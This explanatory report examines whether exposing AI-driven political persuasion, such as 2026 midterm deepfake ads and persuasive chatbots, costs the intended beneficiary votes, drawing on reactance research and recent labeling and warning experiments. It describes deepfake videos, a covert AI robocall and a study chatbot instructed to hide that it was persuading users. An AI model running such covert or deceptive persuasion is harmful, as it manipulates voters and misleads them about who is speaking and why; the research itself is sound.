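# Does exposing AI-driven political persuasion hurt the party it was meant to help?

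## What it means for an exposed campaign to backfire

AI-driven political persuasion is the use of AI to write political messages, talk with voters or run fake accounts in order to change opinions or votes. Political parties, foreign states, companies and private donors pay for it. Occasionally a journalist, researcher or government agency exposes one of these campaigns, and some voters get angry. The campaign backfires if enough of them turn away from the party it was supposed to help that the party ends up with less support than if nobody had run the campaign. How often that happens affects what lawmakers can expect from labeling rules and how much anyone should worry about AI swinging an election.

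One ad from the 2026 US midterm elections has most of the elements of a campaign that could backfire once exposed. In June, a fake online video made with AI showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, in a dress like the one Julie Andrews wore in *The Sound of Music*, singing a rewritten "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, published it. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes the group as aligned with President Donald Trump. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that people had viewed the video millions of times.

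### Sponsor, beneficiary, exposer, voter

Citizens for Sanity was the sponsor, meaning whoever runs or pays for a campaign. The beneficiary, the candidate the ad was meant to help, was Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent. PolitiFact acted as an exposer by telling the public that the scenes were fake. The voters are everyone who might react. An angry voter could blame Citizens for Sanity, Paxton, AI companies, or even the fact-checkers, for making a fuss about a joke, but only anger at Paxton can lose him votes.

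In American elections, the sponsor of an ad is often someone other than the candidate it benefits. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put all ad spending in the Texas Senate race, AI or not, at $96 million for the two weeks to October 11, of which outside groups paid $74 million. About 27 percent of the total favored Talarico. Of the roughly $70 million favoring Paxton, his own campaign paid less than $1 million. A candidate in that position can say, often truthfully, that someone else made the offending ad.

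But Paxton's campaign did release an AI video of its own. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) describes a fake Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis at a desk, then drawing in a Bible with crayons. Twenty seconds in, viewers see a notice at the bottom of the screen that AI generated some of the footage. This is an example of disclosure, in which the sponsor itself says that it used AI, usually in a label required by law. Exposure is when somebody else reveals the campaign, its use of AI or its sponsor to the public.

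Disclosure labels can be hard to see. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee also made a fake Talarico video, and the California television station KEYT reported that the words "AI GENERATED" appeared in small text in a corner for about three seconds, then in smaller, fainter text for more than a minute. Some sponsors leave the label off. The Texas Tribune (2026) found none on an AI video in which Senator John Cornyn's campaign for the Republican nomination depicted a rival, Wesley Hunt, as a show dog. The newspaper's editors added their own AI notice to a screenshot they printed from a different AI video, which is a small act of exposure. Some exposers also have legal powers. OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported that the Secretary of State's office had opened an investigation into whether Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican primary for Congress, broke the state's AI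 disclosure law with a series of social media videos.

Viewers see a label while they are watching the message, and the sponsor chooses the label's size. News of a scandal comes later, usually with an accusation of deceit, and much of its audience never saw the original message. An experiment on labels is therefore only indirect evidence about scandals.

Campaigns also differ in what there is to expose. Citizens for Sanity ran its campaign openly, so only the fakery needed pointing out. The Bulwark, a political news site, noted that the group proudly leaked that it was putting six figures behind the ad. The robocall that reached New Hampshire voters in 2024, in an artificial voice resembling President Joe Biden's, was covert. Tuquero (2024) recalled in *'Not the AI election'* that the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls days later. The person behind the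 call turned out to be a consultant working for Dean Phillips, who was running for the Democratic presidential nomination, so the link between sponsor and beneficiary was part of the news.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Backlash" can mean any hostile reaction to an exposed campaign, whoever the hostility is directed at. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) uses the word differently, for voters' opposition to data centers rather than anger at AI-made ads. A backlash against a campaign can affect the party it was meant to help in three ways, which some invented numbers help distinguish.

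Suppose 100,000 people vote, and 48,000 would choose a certain party without an AI campaign. A hidden campaign wins over 2,000 more, bringing the party's support to 50,000. Then a newspaper reveals the campaign.

Of the 2,000 converts, 800 stop trusting what they heard and go back to their earlier choice. The other 1,200 stay, perhaps because they never read the story or because they still find the argument convincing. Travis Ridout, a political scientist who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, made a similar point in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), saying that voters who recognize an ad as AI-made may still absorb the misinformation in it.

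Meanwhile, 500 of the original 48,000, who would have voted for the party anyway, leave in disgust. The penalty is this support that the party loses because of the revelation itself.

The party now has 48,000 + 1,200 − 500 = 48,700 votes. That is 700 more than if the campaign had never existed, so the campaign has not backfired, although the party has lost 1,300 votes since the story broke and a newspaper could fairly report that the scandal hurt it. The campaign would have backfired if the penalty had been more than 1,200 votes, the number of converts who stayed.

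Now suppose the campaign won over only 100 people. The paper reveals it, 40 of them switch back, and the same 500 loyal voters leave. The party ends on 47,560, which is 440 below where it started, so this time the campaign did backfire. The public was just as angry as before, but the campaign had gained fewer votes to offset the loss. A campaign that persuades hardly anyone is therefore the easiest kind to turn into a net loss. This may be the more realistic case for 2026. Javaid's (2026) report for NPR after the midterms was titled *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

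A sponsor deciding whether to run a campaign also has to consider the chance that someone will expose it, since the sponsor keeps the whole gain if the campaign stays hidden.

### How a survey experiment works

Researchers can't rerun an election without the scandal, so they use survey experiments, which randomly assign what people read. Suppose 2,000 people answer an online questionnaire. All of them read a short profile of a candidate, and a random half also read that the candidate's campaign used AI to fake a video of an opponent. Everyone then rates the candidate from 0 to 100. The people who read only the profile are the control group, whose ratings show how people judge the candidate without the information about the video. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should have about the same mix of ages, parties and temperaments, so a difference in their ratings can be attributed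 to that information.

If the control group gives the candidate 52 on average and the other group gives 47, the estimated effect is minus 5 points. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread in ratings (a standard deviation of 28 points, for example), the margin of error due to chance is about 2.5 points either way, so a drop of 5 is probably real, but a drop of 1 could easily be noise.

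Researchers answer different questions depending on which groups they compare. To capture all three outcomes, they would need four groups, shown here with the invented numbers from the election above.

| Group | What its members see | Would vote for the party |
|---|---|---|
| A | Neither the message nor the revelation | 48.0% |
| B | The message only | 50.0% |
| C | The message, then the revelation | 48.7% |
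| D | The revelation only | 47.5% |

The penalty is the difference between D and A, half a point. The message gained 2 points among people who didn't know its origin (B against A) and 1.2 points among people who did (C against D), and the drop from 2 to 1.2 is the loss of pull. Only a comparison of C with A tests for backfire. In this example C is 0.7 points higher than A, so the campaign did not backfire. An experiment with only A and D can find a penalty but not a backfire, because nobody in it saw the message.

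A small effect on vote choice also takes a much larger sample to detect, which is one reason researchers like rating scales. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.7-point gap in vote choice at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need about 80,000 people in each group. Detecting a 5-point fall on a rating scale takes about 500.

A candidate can lose approval without losing votes. A loyal supporter who lowers a candidate's rating from 80 to 70 after reading about a fake video still prefers that candidate to a rival rated 20. An opponent whose rating drops from 30 to 10 was never going to vote for the candidate. Both responses lower the average rating without changing a vote. The survey setting also exaggerates the effect, because every participant sees the revelation and is asked for a reaction a minute later, whereas real voters may miss the story, or hear it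 in September and vote in November. When exposure does change votes, a supporter who stays home narrows the party's lead by one vote, while one who switches to the rival narrows it by two.

### How common AI campaign material is

The best running count of AI-made political ads in the United States comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks election advertising. Its staff look for ads that carry an AI notice, follow up news reports, and flag footage that looks synthetic, as described in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The project's earlier release, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, gave the first figures in May. Greenwood (2026) reported the October count in the trade press in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, and Deck (2026) gives a total published after the election in *Political campaigns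 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

| 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share of ads from the Republican side | Share of ads with an AI label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 70% | 48% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% | Greenwood |
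| November 12 | not given | $187 million | 90% | not given | Deck |

The same group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 cycle, so the growth is enormous, though from almost nothing. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put total ad spending at more than $7 billion by late October, and the tracking firm AdImpact put it above $10 billion. On either figure, the identified AI ads still account for only about 2 or 3 percent of the total.

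All of these are undercounts, because an AI ad with no label and no obvious fakery is hard to spot. The true share of labeled ads is probably even lower than 27 percent, because the researchers search for labels, which makes labeled ads easier to find. The count also leaves out uses of AI other than ads. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican strategists were using AI to simulate voters' reactions to events, and that one operative expected AI agents to phone voters and try to persuade them.

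The midterm results are consistent with AI campaigns backfiring, but they don't establish it. Republicans ran most of the AI ads, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. Talarico, one of the candidates whom AI fakes targeted most, became the first Democrat since 1988 to win a Senate election in Texas. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* describes a smaller precedent, a 2025 school board race near Columbus, Ohio, in which three Republican-endorsed men released AI clips of their three opponents saying outrageous things and lost.

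None of this is good evidence of backfire. The party that holds the White House usually loses seats in a midterm, and forecasters had projected a Democratic win (McFall, 2026, *The 5 worst campaigns of the 2026 midterms*). The win was larger than expected, but political scientist Michael Traugott blamed the poor Republican campaigns mainly on the candidates Trump had promoted. We also can't observe how the same Texans would have voted without the ads.

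### The links that must all hold

Anger at a campaign reduces the vote for the party it was meant to help only if people hear of the campaign, object to it, blame that party, and change their vote.

Voters may not hear about an exposed campaign, partly because its victim may prefer silence. Talarico's team had to decide whether to condemn the *Sound of Music* ad, and The Bulwark described the risk of a "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to bury something draws more attention to it.

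Voters seem likely to object to deceptive AI ads. In a survey for the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation, which Greenwood cites, 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. A Marist University survey in March, covered in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, found that 85 percent expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Some people will also feel reactance, the urge to restore their freedom of choice when they see someone trying to limit it. But disapproval of a practice in general may not carry over to a particular ad against a candidate one already dislikes, especially when the ad is partly true. Another Citizens for Sanity video showed Talarico rolling out a welcome mat at the border. PolitiFact noted that Talarico had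 talked about a welcome mat, but also about "a lock on the door", which the ad left out.

For an exposed campaign to backfire, voters have to blame the candidate or party it was meant to help. That is easier when the candidate is the sponsor, as with Paxton's crayon video, than when an outside group is. Voters then have to care enough to stay home or switch their vote.

The shares at each step of such a chain multiply. If a quarter of the 48,000 loyal voters in the invented election hear of the campaign, half of those object, a third of the objectors blame the party, and a quarter of those act on it, then 500 leave, which is the penalty used above. If all four shares double, 8,000 leave, which is more than the 2,000 voters the campaign had won over.

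## Why people resist when they notice an attempt to persuade them

Voters who hear about an exposed campaign may not care, and their votes then stay the same. Those who object often feel that somebody tried to manipulate them. Psychologists have studied that reaction since the early 1960s, mostly by warning people that a message aims to change their minds, or by making the message pushy, and then measuring their opinions. In most of these experiments, the message still persuades people who notice the attempt, but less effectively. Only a minority have found people moving away from the message's position, which is the reaction most likely to make a campaign lose more votes than it gains.

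### Reactance theory

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out reactance theory in 1966 and extended it with Sharon Brehm in 1981. According to the theory, people resist pressure in order to protect their freedom to decide for themselves. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, describes a sequence in which a person has a freedom, something threatens it, the threat causes reactance, and the person tries to restore the freedom.

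Suppose a voter is undecided about a rent-control measure and believes she can vote yes, vote no or ignore the question. In the theory, freedoms include opinions and emotions as well as actions, but only those a person knows she has and thinks she can use.

Reactance arises when something makes a freedom harder to exercise, such as a voter's freedom to choose how to vote. A chatbot that keeps telling her she has no choice but to vote yes is an obvious threat to that freedom, but almost any attempt to persuade her is a small one. Reactance is stronger when the freedom matters more to her, so a renter who might lose her apartment should react more sharply than someone who is about to leave town.

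A voter who feels that a chatbot is pressuring her to vote yes can restore her freedom directly by voting no, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. She might also restore it indirectly by warming to the no side, belittling whoever sent the chatbot, denying that there was any threat to her freedom, or defying some other advice. Only some of these reactions lose the yes campaign a vote.

The theory also doesn't specify whom people react against. If a newspaper or a court tells a party's supporters that a hidden campaign manipulated them, some may feel that the newspaper or court is the one trying to take away their choice, and support the party more strongly. This is an inference from the theory, not a finding, but it is a reason not to assume that people will always be angry at the manipulator after exposure.

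For decades researchers inferred reactance from its supposed effects. They could blame it whenever a message failed, which made the theory hard to test, and the Brehms thought nobody could measure it directly. The communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen argued that it could be measured. In 2005 they ran two experiments with messages about flossing and student drinking, some of which threatened the reader's freedom more than others. Participants rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated each message made them, on scales from 0 to 4, and wrote down whatever had gone through their minds while reading. Coders split these notes into separate thoughts, removed feelings and anything unrelated to the message, and counted the thoughts that argued against it.

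Dillard and Shen then compared four accounts of what reactance consists of: counter-arguing alone, anger alone, anger and counter-arguing with separate effects, or an inseparable blend of the two. The blend fitted the data best, with anger and counter-arguing contributing about equally. Rains reached the same conclusion in a later meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) covering 20 studies and 4,942 people. Researchers now usually also check that people felt their freedom was threatened, since bad grammar or an ugly font can make a message irritating too. They typically ask whether people agree with a statement such as "The message tried to make a decision for me."

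Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, note that it is still largely an assumption that people resist persuasion to win back a freedom, because the standard measures capture anger and counter-arguments rather than this motive. They also cite two independent reviews, covering more than 50 years of research, that called for a better explanation of the process. This matters for exposed campaigns because voters can be angry about a fake video without feeling that it restricted their choices, and may just dislike being lied to.

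### Recognizing the tactic

People can also resist without getting angry. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how consumers learn what sellers want and which tactics they use, then use that knowledge to judge both the product and the seller. A shopper who recognizes "only two left in stock" as a sales tactic can calmly discount it and still buy the shoes, while trusting the shop a little less. Similarly, a voter who spots a manipulative ad may give its claims less weight, think worse of the campaign behind it, or both. The lower opinion of the campaign is the effect that could become a penalty.

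This kind of defense depends on noticing the tactic. Most viewers know that a television ad with a candidate's name at the end is meant to win their vote. An AI-run account that poses as a neighbor shows far fewer signs of its purpose. Exposure reveals that purpose, but often long after the conversation.

Reactance is also only one reason people resist persuasion. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists three: a threat to freedom, reluctance to change, and concern about deception. Reluctance to change probably explains why committed partisans ignore the other side's messages whoever sends them. Concern about deception seems to best explain resistance to fake videos, such as those of James Talarico.

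### What a warning does to a message

Forewarning experiments come closest to measuring how much less persuasive a message is when people know its purpose. Researchers tell some participants that a message will try to persuade them, or which side it will take. They then give everyone the message and compare the opinions of warned and unwarned participants.

William Benoit pooled 12 of these studies in 1998 and found that warned people were harder to persuade, with an average correlation of 0.18 between warning and resistance. For comparison with other studies, that is equivalent to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations (*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)).

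Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled a larger set and got almost the same figure, 0.38. On a 0-to-100 candidate rating with a standard deviation of 28 points, that would be a loss of about 11 points. Warnings weakened the message in the great majority of their 17 comparisons, but the effect varied a lot.

| Comparison in Wood and Quinn | Number of comparisons | Difference in opinion, in standard deviations (minus = away from the message) |
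|---|---|---|
| Warning and message, against message only | 17 | −0.38 |
| The same, when the issue affected people directly | 6 | −0.92 |
| The same, when it hardly affected them | 6 | −0.01 |
| The same, when a task distracted people after the warning | 3 | +0.20 (could be chance) |
| Warning and message, against neither | 7 | +0.21 |

In a 1979 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, warning people about a persuasion attempt had a larger effect when the issue was more relevant to them. College students received a message about a change in university policy, and about half were warned that it was trying to persuade them. Overall, the warned students were half a standard deviation less persuaded than the others. The gap was 1.32 standard deviations among students who thought the change would come soon and 0.17 among those who thought it was years away. The groups were small (about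 20 each among students expecting an early change), so the exact figures are uncertain.

The bottom row of the table shows whether warnings backfired. On average, the warned group ended up closer to the message than people who got neither warning nor message, as it did in five of the seven comparisons. In the other two, warned people moved away from the message, but only one of those shifts, in a 1971 experiment by Dean and colleagues, was too large to put down to chance. In three of the studies where a message worked and a warning weakened it, warned people moved roughly 30 to 65 percent as far as unwarned people did. These are old and mostly small studies, and if other experiments vary as much as these seven, the true average could be a slight shift away from the message. Still, they suggest that a warning usually removes only part of a message's effect.

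People moved away from a message's position more reliably when they cared about the issue and had a reason to think about it. In three studies, people who expected a message about an issue that affected them moved away from its position by 0.31 before it arrived. In two experiments from 1977, Petty and Cacioppo asked students who had been warned of a message to write down their thoughts before hearing it. These students ended up about 0.75 standard deviations further from the message's position than students who received neither warning nor message. If elections work the same way, exposure is most likely to backfire among voters who already hold strong views and have time to argue back, but many of them were never going to support the party.

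Wood and Quinn doubted that reactance, the urge to defend one's freedom, explained these results. If it did, a warning that somebody intends to persuade people should provoke more resistance than a warning that only names the topic and the side. The figures were similar, at 0.45 for intent alone and 0.42 for topic and side. Distraction eliminated the effect, which suggests instead that people use the time after a warning to rehearse arguments for what they already believe. Wood and Quinn didn't consider reactance refuted, because few of the original researchers had measured what their participants felt.

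Wood and Quinn also found that people who had been warned shifted toward the message's position before hearing it, by 0.37 on average. The shift was larger when they expected an expert to speak (0.71), and it largely disappeared if the researchers canceled the message. Wood and Quinn's explanation is that people would rather agree in advance than feel gullible later. So people can react quite differently to the prospect of persuasion than to the message itself.

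The comparison with exposure is imperfect because people in all these studies received the warning at most 15 minutes before the message. Wood and Quinn left out experiments in which people learned about the persuader's aims afterwards. A voter who discovers in October that she was chatting with a bot in September has already heard its arguments and may have forgotten where she heard them.

### An experiment with campaigners and chatbots

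None of the research discussed so far involved AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) aimed to separate two things people might dislike about an AI campaign: that it tries to change their minds and that it uses a machine to talk to them. They surveyed 1,800 people in the United Kingdom in February 2026 and another 1,800 in the United States in March through the online platform Prolific, with quotas for age, gender and party.

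Each participant first named a political or social issue that mattered to them. The most common were the cost of living, immigration, healthcare and climate change, and participants rated their issue's importance at an average of 6.46 out of 7 in the US and 6.22 in the UK. They then read one of four short scenarios, assigned at random, in which a campaign with a different position on the issue contacted them.

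In two of the scenarios a human campaigner made contact, and in the other two an AI chatbot did. Each had an informing version, which answered questions about the campaign's position and let the participant decide what to do with the information, and a persuading version, which tried to change the participant's opinion, used "persuasion techniques" and adapted its arguments to the participant's replies. With this 2×2 design, researchers can use the same participants to measure the effect of using AI, the effect of persuasive intent, and whether the two together are worse than the sum of their separate effects. About 450 people in each country read each scenario.

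Participants then rated six outcomes on seven-point scales: their interest in taking part, how much the outreach threatened their freedom, how acceptable it was, whether it benefited public debate, whether they would avoid such campaigns in future, and their opinion of the organization behind it. For the last of these, they rated whether the organization was untrustworthy, deserved support, and harmed its own cause, and whether the public should hold it accountable.

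| Outcome (1–7 scale) | Persuading vs. informing, US | Persuading vs. informing, UK | AI vs. human, US | AI vs. human, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | −0.18* | −0.23 | +0.02* | −0.03* |
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Good for public debate | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Would avoid such campaigns | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
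| Bad opinion of the organization | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

*Differences marked with an asterisk are small enough to be chance.*

Persuasive intent increased people's sense that their freedom was threatened three to five times as much as the use of AI did. But the use of AI reduced goodwill toward the organization by about 0.4 standard deviations in both the US and the UK, more than persuasive intent did. The two losses add up. Compared with a human who only gave information, a chatbot that tried to persuade lowered the organization's rating by 0.93 points in the US and 0.88 points in the UK.

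Yet people were no less interested in talking to a chatbot than to a person. Average interest was below the scale's midpoint of 4, at 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that a campaign that only counts how many people use its chatbot won't notice that it is losing their trust.

### The AI penalty

The AI penalty is the lower rating people give political outreach because a machine, not a person, carries it out. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had already used the term in a 2025 study of public deliberation, where people were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion when an AI facilitated.

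One explanation for the penalty is that people have views about who should do political persuasion. A canvasser may believe in the cause, and voters can hold her responsible for what she says, but a chatbot has no convictions and answers to nobody. Earlier research found that people accept algorithms more readily for technical tasks than for moral or personal ones, and forming a political opinion looks more like a moral task.

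The best evidence that this differs from reactance is that AI and persuasive intent had their largest effects on different measures. In an additional analysis of the statement "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate," AI raised agreement by 0.37 standard deviations in the US and 0.36 in the UK, while persuasive intent raised it by 0.21 and 0.28. Persuasive intent had the larger effect on the sense of threatened freedom, raising it by 0.53 in the US and 0.51 in the UK, compared with 0.11 and 0.17 for AI.

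The organization lost more by using a chatbot instead of a person to inform people (0.62 points in the US, 0.63 in the UK) than to persuade them (0.49 and 0.33). This suggests that people didn't object to AI mainly because they found it pushy, since they would then have minded it less when it only answered questions. Campaigns with the most harmless purposes, such as voter information services, may therefore lose the most by switching to AI.

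Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not plan the single-statement analysis before collecting their data. The two effects overlap, since AI also slightly raised the sense of threat and persuasive intent also struck people as improper. They asked about threats to freedom but not about anger or counter-arguments, which Dillard and Shen used to measure reactance. So the results fit reactance theory without showing that participants felt reactance.

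Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that AI would amplify the dislike of persuasion, because a tireless machine that adapts its arguments seems harder to resist than a person. Their pretest fit this prediction, with an AI penalty of 0.35 points for informing and 0.75 for persuading. The main study found no amplification. In the UK, compared with a human informer, a human persuader lowered the organization's rating by 0.55 points and an informing chatbot lowered it by 0.63. If these effects had added up, a persuading chatbot would have lowered the rating by 1.18 points, but it lowered it by only 0.88.

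One explanation is that people average their impressions, so a second bad feature changes their overall judgment less than it would alone. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also suggest that British voters, who see shorter and more tightly regulated campaigns, reject persuasive outreach so firmly that AI can't make their reaction much worse. Their evidence is that only the UK had statistically reliable interactions, on four of the six outcomes. But the American results lean in the same direction on all six, so the two countries may differ less than this suggests. Either way, the average opinion of the organization was only about 4.5 out of 7, so participants had plenty of room to be harsher.

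The AI penalty was larger among people who worried more about AI in general and, in the United States, among people on the left. Republican-aligned groups ran most of the identified AI ads in the 2026 midterms, so the Americans who disapprove most may often be people who would not have voted for those groups' candidates anyway.

### How far the result reaches

Participants imagined being contacted and did not talk to a campaigner or a chatbot. This is a smaller problem for studying exposure, since most people who read about an AI campaign in the news will never have talked to the bot either. But the chatbot in the scenario was openly a chatbot, while a real scandal often involves a hidden sponsor or a fake identity, and concern about deception might make the reaction stronger. The scenario also stated that the campaign used persuasion techniques, which few campaigns would admit, and some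 of the dislike may come from that wording.

At the end of the survey, more than 95 percent of those who had read about a chatbot remembered doing so, compared with only 65 percent of Americans and 61 percent of Britons who had read about a human campaigner. When Jungherr and Rauchfleisch adjusted for this forgetting, the AI penalty for the organization in the US rose from 0.55 to 0.87 points. The main figures may therefore understate the effect on people who took in what they read.

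The organization had no name, so participants rated it knowing only its methods and that it disagreed with them. Voters' long-held loyalty to or dislike of real parties may outweigh a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale. Other experiments test whether voters punish a party they know. All four groups read about some kind of outreach, so this experiment can compare kinds of campaign, but it can't show whether an organization would have done better by not campaigning.

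The biggest gap is that the campaign in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's study always opposed the participant's view. In the invented election of 100,000 voters, the penalty came from supporters who left the party in disgust. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch mostly tested how people react to a campaign on the other side of an issue they care about, and they say the penalties may be strongest in that case.

Reactance is unlikely to drive away a party's own supporters, because a message that agrees with them doesn't threaten their freedom to think as they do. This fits the limited evidence from four studies in Wood and Quinn, where warning people about a message on their own side made no clear difference to their opinions. The AI penalty could reach supporters more easily, since people can agree with a campaign and still think it shouldn't use AI to make its case. If exposure does drive a party's own voters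 away, offense at its methods is a more likely cause than reactance.

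## Whether a message still persuades once its AI source is known

In the invented election, 60 percent of the voters whom the hidden campaign had won over (1,200 of 2,000) were assumed to stay with the party after the newspaper's story. Recent experiments have found that a message loses almost none of its effect when people learn that an AI wrote it, but a chatbot can lose about half of its effect when they learn that somebody instructed it to change their minds.

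### Labels that identify the author as AI

In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a short message supporting one of four policies, on geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes or the legal liability of social media platforms. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all four messages. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, told some participants that an "expert AI model" trained in US policy had generated the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and gave the rest no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

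The message increased support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed that effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, give or take about 1.8 points, so it could have removed at most about a fifth of the effect. The message increased support by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, a gap that could be due to chance. The labels also made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

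Most participants believed the label they saw, 92 percent overall and 94.6 percent among those who saw the AI label. When the researchers excluded those who didn't, the AI label still made no difference compared with no label, though the gap between the AI and human labels widened to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Among older participants, however, the AI-labeled message was about 3 points less persuasive than the human-labeled one.

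The AI label was flattering because it called the model an expert, and the message was not linked to any party or campaign. Few Americans had firm views on these policies. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier version of the paper that they wanted topics on which people were open to persuasion, so that any effect of the label would be easier to detect. An AI label on an ad about abortion or a Senate candidate might work differently.

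Labels on chatbots seem to matter just as little. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. This is probably because the label told them nothing new. When asked afterwards, 98 to 99 percent of every group said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

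Pictures are different from text because an argument for drug imports is equally good whoever wrote it, while a picture of an event is evidence only if the event happened. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling an AI-generated image reduced people's belief in the claims it implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The evidence on text isn't unanimous, though. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarizes work by Ji and Zhang, who found that an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss.

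### Warnings about bias and motive

Warning people that a chatbot is politically biased makes it less persuasive. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans between December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that each immigrant who takes a job leaves one less for a citizen. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

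Before the chat, some participants read a light warning. Republicans read that developers often train models like ChatGPT on a lot of left-leaning material, which could produce "subtle biases" against conservative positions. Democrats read the same warning with the sides reversed. The heavy warning added true information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help reelect Biden, while Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

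Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the heavy one, so the warnings reduced the effect by 23 and 28 percent. Among people who had strongly held the belief, 34.4 percent gave it up completely without a warning and 22.1 percent after the heavy one. The heavy warning also reduced people's general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations and their willingness to have AI challenge their opinions again by 0.20.

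DiGiuseppe and Robison then had another AI model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative or dismissive. People who had read the heavy warning wrote more, argued more, and showed little sign of disengaging. This resembles the older forewarning experiments, in which people resisted by rehearsing counter-arguments.

A shorter warning that didn't mention party had a larger effect. In two experiments for *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a bot about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Some first read that language models can sound confident and still be wrong or one-sided, and that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48 percent, give or take about 11. Also telling people which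 side their bot would take made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, which could be chance.

The warning probably worked because it raised the question of motive. DiGiuseppe and Robison also showed one group a neutral notice saying that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts and that people should treat them as helpful tools. Both partisan warnings reduced the chatbot's influence significantly more than this notice did. The notice described unintended bias, whereas a chatbot prompted to manipulate readers serves the purpose of whoever prompted it.

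### "A machine wrote this" and "this source wants to move you"

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this distinction directly by giving a third group both the AI label and the chatbot's purpose. These participants read which policy the chatbot would promote and that it was meant to make them support it. They also saw its instructions, including one not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. The chatbot behaved the same way in all three groups.

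Knowing the purpose halved the shift in opinion, from 12.6 points among people who saw no label to 6.3. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. Participants who knew the purpose found the conversation more manipulative (by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale) and argued against it more in their heads (by 0.49), but they were not significantly angrier, and anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. This looks more like people recognizing a tactic and discounting it than like reactance, which should involve anger as well as counter-arguments.

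The campaign behind the bot lost some goodwill too. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who knew the bot's purpose rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable and supported penalties against it 0.35 points more. The AI label alone caused no such loss. This seems to contradict Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's earlier finding that people think worse of an organization that uses a chatbot, but they compared a chatbot with a human campaigner, whereas here everybody talked to a bot and nearly everybody knew it.

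| What people learned | Study | Change in opinion without the information | Share of the change that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | 9.7 of 100 points | about all |
| The chat partner is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 of 100 | about all |
| The chatbot leans toward the other party (light warning) | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 1.20 of 4 | 77% |
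| The same, with details about the company's head (heavy warning) | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 1.20 of 4 | 72% |
| People can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | 8.4 of 100 | 52% |
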